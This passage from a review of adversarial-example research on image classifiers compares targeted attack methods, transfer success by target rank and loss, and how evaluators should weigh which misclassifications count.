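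Nine runs on one photograph are little evidence, but they show a problem with this way of measuring how large a perturbation each target needs. The smallest perturbation that reaches "golden retriever" depends on the model and the original image, not on where the search began. At least one of the three searches must therefore have ended with a perturbation well above the minimum. Perturbation sizes varied about as much within a class as between classes, so an attacker who compared targets using one starting picture for each could easily rank them wrongly.

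A better starting picture can save a lot of queries. Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, argue that it should be close to the original and differ from it in as few pixels as possible, so that the search covers fewer dimensions. They cut the most distinctive regions, such as an animal's face, out of target-class pictures and pasted them onto the original at random sizes and positions. They made 50 candidates for each image, tried them closest first, and started the search from the first one the model classified as the target.

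They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random targets, using an existing attack that normally starts from the closest full picture of the target class. The median number of queries fell from 5,485 to 1,541, and to 1,028 after they tuned the attack to the new starting points. The success rate within 500 queries rose from 4% to 29%, and to 32% with tuning.

Part of the saving comes from a lenient definition of success. Success required an L2 change below 25.89, equivalent to shifting every colour value by 5% of its range, and some pasted pictures met that limit before the attack had done anything. Diehl and colleagues themselves object that a picture that visibly contains both a car and a dog shouldn't count as an adversarial example when the model outputs "dog".

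Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, keep the full target-class image but protect its edges, on the theory that they do much to preserve the label. Their attack first blends the smooth areas of the whole image towards the original, then works on small patches. Across 1,000 image pairs and four networks, it needed 251 queries on average to cut the starting distance by 60%, compared with 845 for the next best attack.

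The perturbation is still large after a 60% cut. On ResNet-50, the median L2 distance after 400 queries was 48.8, whereas shifting every colour value by 5% of its full range would give 19.4 at the same image size. The attack is best seen as a fast first step, and Swaminathan and Akgün use its result as the starting point for a slower attack that follows the decision boundary.

### Target rank and transfer

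An attacker with a substitute model can compute gradients, but only for the substitute. The attack succeeds if an image made to reach the target on the substitute also reaches it on the original. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) tested how this varies with the target's rank on the unchanged image. The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and an L-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for robust ImageNet models. It compared cross-entropy with a simpler loss, $-Z_t$, which just raises the target's logit.

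Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, repeated the test with ResNet-50 as the substitute and DenseNet-121 as the original, and added a version of cross-entropy that first divides all logits by 10. The table gives the percentage of attacks that reached the target on the original model.

| Loss | Runner-up | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
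| Cross-entropy, first study | 89.9 | 76.7 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 37.0 | 25.1 |
| Cross-entropy, repeat | 77.4 | 58.6 | 26.9 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| Target logit, first study | 83.8 | 81.3 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 65.1 | 52.8 |
| Target logit, repeat | 83.7 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 52.4 |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 10 | 89.0 | 87.8 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 62.5 |

Lower-ranked targets were harder to reach with every loss. The two studies report similar figures for the target-logit loss, but the repeat's figures for cross-entropy are much lower, and neither study explains why. Which loss looked better also depended on the target. In the first study, cross-entropy looked better when the target was the runner-up, but it succeeded less than half as often as the target-logit loss when the target was the least likely class.

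These are success rates at one large perturbation budget, so they don't show how much more the image has to change for a low-ranked target. They are also averages over images, so for a given image the class ranked 200th may still transfer better than the one ranked 10th.

### Why raising the target's logit transfers better

An attack on a known model can stop as soon as the target takes the lead. An attack meant for another model has to go further, because the other model's boundary lies somewhere else. Cross-entropy is badly suited to this. If $w_i$ is the last layer's weight vector for class $i$ and $F_i$ its probability, following the cross-entropy gradient moves the features along

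$$\sum_{i \neq t} F_i\,(w_t - w_i)$$

The size of this sum depends on the probability left to the non-target classes. With two classes, the non-target class has a probability of 50% when the two logits are equal, 0.7% when the target leads by 5 logit units, and 0.005% when it leads by 10. Weng and colleagues tracked 50 adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and found that the target's lead rose quickly and then levelled off under cross-entropy, but kept growing under the target-logit loss, which always moves the features along $w_t$.

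The shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation, because these attacks use only the gradient's sign and would keep taking full steps until the computer rounded the gradient to zero. The gradient's direction probably matters too. Once the target leads on the substitute, nearly all the remaining probability belongs to a few strong competing classes, so cross-entropy mainly increases the target's lead over those. The original model may have different strong competitors.

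Dividing the logits by a constant spreads the probability over more classes, which helps with both problems. Although this doesn't move any decision boundaries, a divisor of 5 raised transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 from 42.7% to 77.8% after 300 steps. Multiplying the logits by 2 instead lowered it to 19.5%. Divisors of 50 or 100 gave results close to those of the target-logit loss. This is expected from the formula, because all the probabilities become nearly equal, so the competitors' weight vectors roughly cancel and only $w_t$ remains.

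Transfer success also depends on the number of steps. Between the same two networks, Zhao and colleagues found that the target-logit loss succeeded on 29.3% of images after 20 steps and 72.5% after 300, while cross-entropy rose only from 26.9% to 42.6%. Earlier studies had usually stopped at 20 steps or fewer, so they made targeted transfer look harder than it is and missed most of the difference between the losses.

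The deeper push may also explain why rank matters less with the target-logit loss. In the first study, the drop from the runner-up to the least likely class was 31 points with that loss and 65 with cross-entropy. As with Carlini and Wagner's confidence parameter, the starting gap matters less as the required lead grows. Neither study measured the gradients, so this explanation is a conjecture.

### Queries by type of target

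Substitutes and queries work well together. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, attack 20 substitute models at once with a weighted sum of their losses. If the resulting image fails on the original model, they try both raising and lowering one substitute's weight, query the original model with the two new images, and keep the better one. They therefore search over only 20 weights instead of every colour value in the image.

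One experiment compared three types of target on 100 photographs, with DenseNet-121 as the original model. The middle row uses the dataset's own target labels as a substitute for random ones.

| Target | Average probability on the unchanged image | Success | Mean queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 | 2 |
| Label assigned by the dataset | 0.0000089 | 100% | 1.64 | 13 |
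| Least likely class | 0.000000017 | 97% | 2.20 | 15 |

Cai and colleagues call the runner-up the "easiest" target and the least likely class the "hardest" based on confidence rankings, but they did not attack every class to check. The results follow the order the names imply, but the differences are small given that the least likely class starts out millions of times less probable than the runner-up. The median was one query for all three types of target, so most images reached even the least likely class on the first query.

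The budget was again 16/255, and having 20 varied substitutes gives the attacker a great advantage. With the dataset's labels, the attack on VGG-19 succeeded for 54% of images on the first query and 96% within 50 queries. The method needs fewer queries because it does more computation on the attacker's own models, about 18 seconds per query on a graphics card.

### Targeted transfer in 2025 and 2026

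Later work has improved targeted transfer without removing the effect of rank. In *Everywhere Attack*, a 2025 conference paper, Zeng, Cui and colleagues observed that two networks often rely on different parts of an image to recognize the same target class. They divide the image into 16 blocks, pick nine at random at each step, and push each of the nine separately towards the target, along with the whole image. The table shows the average success rate on four other models, first for random targets and then for the least likely class.

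| Substitute | Target-logit loss | Target-logit loss with block attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.6% / 25.8% | 49.7% / 36.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2% / 12.3% | 38.5% / 26.4% |
| VGG-16 | 7.7% / 3.9% | 15.2% / 8.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.1% / 3.0% | 8.4% / 8.1% |

The choice of substitute affects success even more than the target's rank. The least likely class was clearly harder to reach when the substitute was one of the first three networks, but not when it was Inception-v3, where success was so rare that other obstacles probably mattered more. The strongest combination added a technique that mixes in features from other, unaltered images. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, its success rate was 69.8% for random targets and 59.1% for the least likely class.

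Commercial systems are harder to steer to a chosen class. On Google Cloud Vision, Zhao and colleagues got the target into the ten returned labels for 18 of 100 photographs, while removing the correct label worked for 51. In Zeng and colleagues' test, the attack succeeded 6% of the time with the target-logit loss alone and 47% with their strongest combination.

Some methods train a separate network to generate the perturbations, and the best-known version needs a new generator for every target class. An attacker can produce adversarial images very quickly once the generator is trained, but has to choose the target before training. Covering all of ImageNet would take 1,000 generators for each substitute model.

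Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many of these attacks under the same conditions, using the target labels that come with the dataset. With a ResNet-50 substitute, an attack called L2T had the highest average success rate, 56.6%. That average includes the substitute itself, where L2T always succeeded, and five defences. On the seven other undefended networks, L2T reached the target 77.6% of the time on average, compared with 54.0% for the block attack.

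L2T succeeded on less than 3% of images against four of the five defences, and on only 0.2% against the adversarially trained model. Almost every other attack did about as badly against these four. The exception is OPS, listed at 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, where no other targeted attack exceeded 0.3%. Untargeted attacks in the same benchmark scored roughly 40% to 50% on that model, so the OPS figure may include images given any wrong label, not just the target. The fifth defence removes noise from the image before an ordinary network classifies it. It stopped far fewer attacks, and L2T reached the target on 86.8% of images.

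## Which classes attacks end in, and how serious those errors are

Untargeted attacks move most images into a class that the model already ranked highly, and often into one that people would also find similar, such as another breed of dog. Researchers disagree about whether such errors should count.

### Where transferred ImageNet examples end

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined the wrong labels given to 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred from one network to another. They attacked 19,025 photographs that all seven of their networks classified correctly, using PGD (with an L-infinity budget of 38/255) and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Each attack pushed the image towards a selected class, but any wrong label on the second network counted as a success.

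Of these examples, 59.6% ended in one of the top three classes for the unaltered photograph and 71.1% in one of the top five. The correct class ranks first, so the top three include only two of the 999 wrong classes, and the top five only four. The two attacks gave nearly the same percentages.

ImageNet arranges its classes in a hierarchy by meaning, so Ozbulak and colleagues could check how often attacked images were misclassified into another class in the same group. The table's last column gives the share expected if all 999 wrong classes were equally likely.

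| Group of the original image | Classes in group | Ended in the same group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Motor vehicles | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% |
| Edible fruit | 10 | 23.0% | 0.9% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The figure for canines is the highest partly because ImageNet has so many dog breeds. Relative to chance, felines stayed in their group more often than canines did. Mechanisms rarely stayed in theirs, probably because objects that people group by function need not look alike.

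The perturbation budget was more than nine times the usual 4/255 for robust ImageNet models. Ozbulak and colleagues chose it to get many examples that transfer, and they counted only those that did, so the percentages may not hold for small perturbations or for attacks on a known model. Photographs that are easy to attack also carry more weight, because one photograph can supply an example for each attack and pair of networks. Canines made up 13% of the photographs but 18% of the examples.

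The count also leaves open which class needed the smallest perturbation, since it records only where each image ended.

### Pairs of classes on robust models

Adversarially trained models show a similar pattern. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss on CIFAR-10 classifiers and averaged the results over the 17 most robust models. Most errors were confusions between a few pairs of classes, usually in both directions. Some pairs are similar in meaning, such as cat and dog or car and truck. Others, such as plane and ship or deer and frog, tend to share a background.

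Targeted attacks give related results, so untargeted search alone does not explain the pattern. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) describes PGD attacks targeting each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10. On the robust network, the attacks moved images from the six animal classes into other animal classes more easily than into vehicle classes. This division was weaker on the network without adversarial training, although *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) also reports that attacked cat images are usually classified as dogs.

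Untargeted attacks may overlook classes they could reach. Schwinn and colleagues designed a loss called Jitter, which adds random noise to the outputs at each step so the attack explores more classes. It gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 19 models they tested. The gap between Jitter and the next best loss was 13.8 points on one model and at most 2.3 on the others.

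Jitter also rescales the logits, which accounts for some of this. Schwinn and colleagues measured the effects of rescaling and noise separately on the model with the largest gain, whose logits were unusually close to zero. Rescaling lowered its robust accuracy by 34 points, and the noise lowered it by another 11.

### The cheapest target for each digit

In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) attacked 1,000 MNIST images on a small network, targeting every wrong digit in turn, and recorded which target needed the smallest perturbation for each image.

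They did this with several algorithms, of which Algorithms 2 and 4 are the most useful to compare. Both use a linear approximation of the network to find the smallest L2 change that would make the target the top class, apply a tenth of that change, and repeat. Algorithm 2 can change any pixel, while Algorithm 4 treats each pixel's change as a multiple of its original value and so cannot change blank pixels. For each digit, the table shows the target that most often needed the smallest change and the share of images for which it did.

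| Original digit | Algorithm 2, any pixel | Algorithm 4, ink only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (38%) | 5 (49%) |
| 1 | 3 (42%) | 2 and 8 (19% each) |
| 2 | 3 (57%) | 3 (52%) |
| 3 | 5 (57%) | 5 (48%) |
| 4 | 9 (64%) | 9 (36%) |
| 5 | 3 (53%) | 3 (40%) |
| 6 | 5 (52%) | 5 (39%) |
| 7 | 2 (40%) | 3 (38%) |
| 8 | 3 (40%) | 3 (28%) |
| 9 | 7 (42%) | 4 (63%) |

The most common target class for the digits 1, 7 and 9 changed between Algorithm 2 and Algorithm 4. For 9, it changed from 7 to 4. Beerens and Higham explain this by the two common ways of writing a 4, one of which looks like a 9 without the top of its loop. An attack that cannot draw on the background can still turn a 9 into this kind of 4 by removing ink.

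An attacker who always chose the class that most often needed the smallest perturbation for a given digit would pick the best target for just under half of the images with Algorithm 2 and about 41% with Algorithm 4, compared with 11% for a random choice. The original class is therefore a useful clue, but the best target still varies a lot from image to image. Beerens and Higham did not compare the best targets with the logit ranking, so their tables don't show how often the class with the second-highest logit needed the smallest perturbation.

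Under Algorithm 2, the digit 0 was the target requiring the smallest perturbation for at most 3% of the images of any other digit. Papernot and colleagues had found 0 to be one of the easiest targets, probably in part because their attack could only add white pixels. The results may also differ because a target can be fairly easy to reach from every digit without being the easiest from any of them.

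### A map of likely wrong classes

Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tried to predict the wrong classes without running an attack first. They compared four distances between classes:

- the distance between class centres after t-SNE has reduced the data to two dimensions
- the ordinary Euclidean distance between class centres in the full space
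- that Euclidean distance multiplied by a factor based on the angle between the centres
- the "hopping distance", which links each image to its nearest neighbours and counts the links needed to get from one class to another

The hopping distance between a cat image and a dog image is 1 if the dog image is among the cat image's nearest neighbours, and 2 if the search has to pass through one other image first. Pan and colleagues average these distances for each pair of classes.

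The map connects two classes if the distance between them is at most the "forbidden distance", which is the model's average hopping distance. Closer classes receive a higher probability of being confused. Summing these probabilities over all the original classes gives the $k$ most likely wrong labels.

Of the four distances, the hopping distance predicted errors best. With $k = 4$, its reported accuracy was 55.3% on MNIST, 64.8% on Fashion-MNIST, and 99.9% and 94.4% on two CIFAR-10 networks. If errors were spread evenly, four classes picked at random would cover about 40% of them, so the MNIST result is a modest improvement over chance.

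The CIFAR-10 results look much better, but they come only from the single-step fast gradient sign method, with budgets extending far beyond the usual 8/255. Large steps may send most images to a few classes, in which case a list of four classes would nearly always be right. Pan and colleagues also compare their figures with the accuracy of methods that detect adversarial examples, which is a different task.

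The forbidden distance is not an established limit either. The proof that an attack can't exceed it assumes that rule. In the experiments, the average distance between the original and wrong classes stayed below the limit, but individual attacks could have exceeded it. An evaluator could use the map to decide which classes to try first, but not to rule any out.

### Why target the least likely class?

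Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, considered many untargeted errors on ImageNet uninteresting, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They wanted errors more like mistaking a dog for an aeroplane. Their method therefore targets the least likely class and repeatedly lowers the cross-entropy loss for that label:

$$t = \arg\min_i F_i(x) \qquad\qquad x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k - \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x_k,t))\big)$$

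The step size $\eta$ was 1/255, and $P$ kept the image within the budget. The attack took 10 steps at a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps at 16/255.

The method made the network misclassify most images even with fairly small perturbations, but Kurakin and colleagues measured how often the network still gave the correct label, not how often it gave the least likely one. If the attack pushed an image of a dog towards "aeroplane" and the network labelled it as another breed, that would still have counted as an error.

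The least likely class is also an imperfect proxy for a serious error. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, argue that it can depend on incidental details of the image, such as the background or another object in view. They prefer a fixed list of targets, chosen by using a language model or a model trained on images and text to measure how similar the class names are.

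The tests used three ordinary ImageNet networks. With targets chosen using CLIP, Carlini and Wagner's attack reached the most similar class for 26% to 47% of images and the least similar for 1% to 9%. PGD reached both at least 99% of the time. Carlini and Wagner's attack can normally reach any target on undefended networks, so its low success here probably reflects its settings. Similarity of meaning thus affected how often the weaker attack succeeded, but PGD's success rates were too close to 100% to show whether similar classes needed smaller perturbations.

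### The case for counting every error

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner agreed that confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may not mean much. They used random targets on ImageNet because reaching a chosen class is harder and so is stronger evidence that an attack works. They added that defenders find untargeted attacks harder to resist.

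*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) cited the argument about dog breeds but applied it to a defence that trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. The paper used only targeted attacks on ImageNet, for both training and evaluation, and reported 27.9% accuracy at a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier method.

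Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, replied that a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks. Suppose that, for every image, an attacker can reach exactly one of the 999 wrong classes within the perturbation budget. An attack that targets a random class would then succeed on about 0.1% of images, so the model would look almost perfectly robust even though some perturbation within the budget fools it on every image.

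The defence also failed under its own threat model. When Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the released model, accuracy fell to 0.6% with random targets and 0.1% without a target. Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10 steps, and told Engstrom's group that the original results came from different, unreleased models. The short attacks probably hid much more of the weakness than the choice of targets did.

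Ozbulak and colleagues give a different reason to discount similar classes. They call many such errors "plausible misclassifications" and question whether these count as successes for the attacker. But all seven of their networks had classified the original photographs correctly, including the dog breeds, before the attack changed the pixels, so for a test of robustness these errors are real failures.

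### How the attacker's aim settles the question

Some researchers count only errors that cross a boundary between broad groups of classes. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls these hierarchical adversarial examples, and *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) proposes attacks designed to cause large errors in meaning. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead weights each error, so that mistaking a foxhound for a wolfhound counts less than mistaking it for a fire engine.

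The distance in meaning between two classes doesn't determine how harmful it is to confuse them. Two speed-limit signs are close in meaning and may differ by one digit, but confusing 30 with 80 could cause a crash. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends starting from the adversary's goal. For example, someone defending a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

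We can write this as a set $H$ of labels that serve the attacker. The relevant distance is then the smallest perturbation cost within that set:

$$d_H(x) = \min_{t \in H} d_t(x)$$

If the attacker accepts any error, $H$ contains every wrong class and $d_H$ is the input margin. If the attacker needs one particular label, $H$ contains only that class.

Suppose a car's classifier is given an image of a stop sign. The perturbation costs are 0.3 for "give way", 0.6 for "speed limit 30", 0.8 for "speed limit 80" and 1.2 for "cycle path", the least likely class.

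| Attacker's aim | Labels that serve it | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | All four | 0.3 |
| Make the car drive on without slowing to give way | Either speed limit | 0.6 |
| Make the car speed up to 80 | "Speed limit 80" | 0.8 |

With a perturbation budget of 0.5, the model fails a test of general robustness but resists the two more specific attacks. With a budget of 0.7, an attacker can also make the car drive on. A test aimed only at "cycle path" would pass the model at both budgets and so miss both the minor error and the dangerous one. An evaluator concerned with serious errors should therefore look for the harmful class that takes the smallest perturbation to reach, which need not be the least likely class.

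Carlini and colleagues doubt that many real attackers have a financial motive to fool self-driving cars. They also give reasons to test robustness without any attacker in mind, such as finding the worst that rare, random disturbances could do. For that purpose, the evaluator must decide which errors the system can tolerate. If it can tolerate none, the right target is the wrong class that takes the smallest perturbation to reach, even when it is only another breed of dog.
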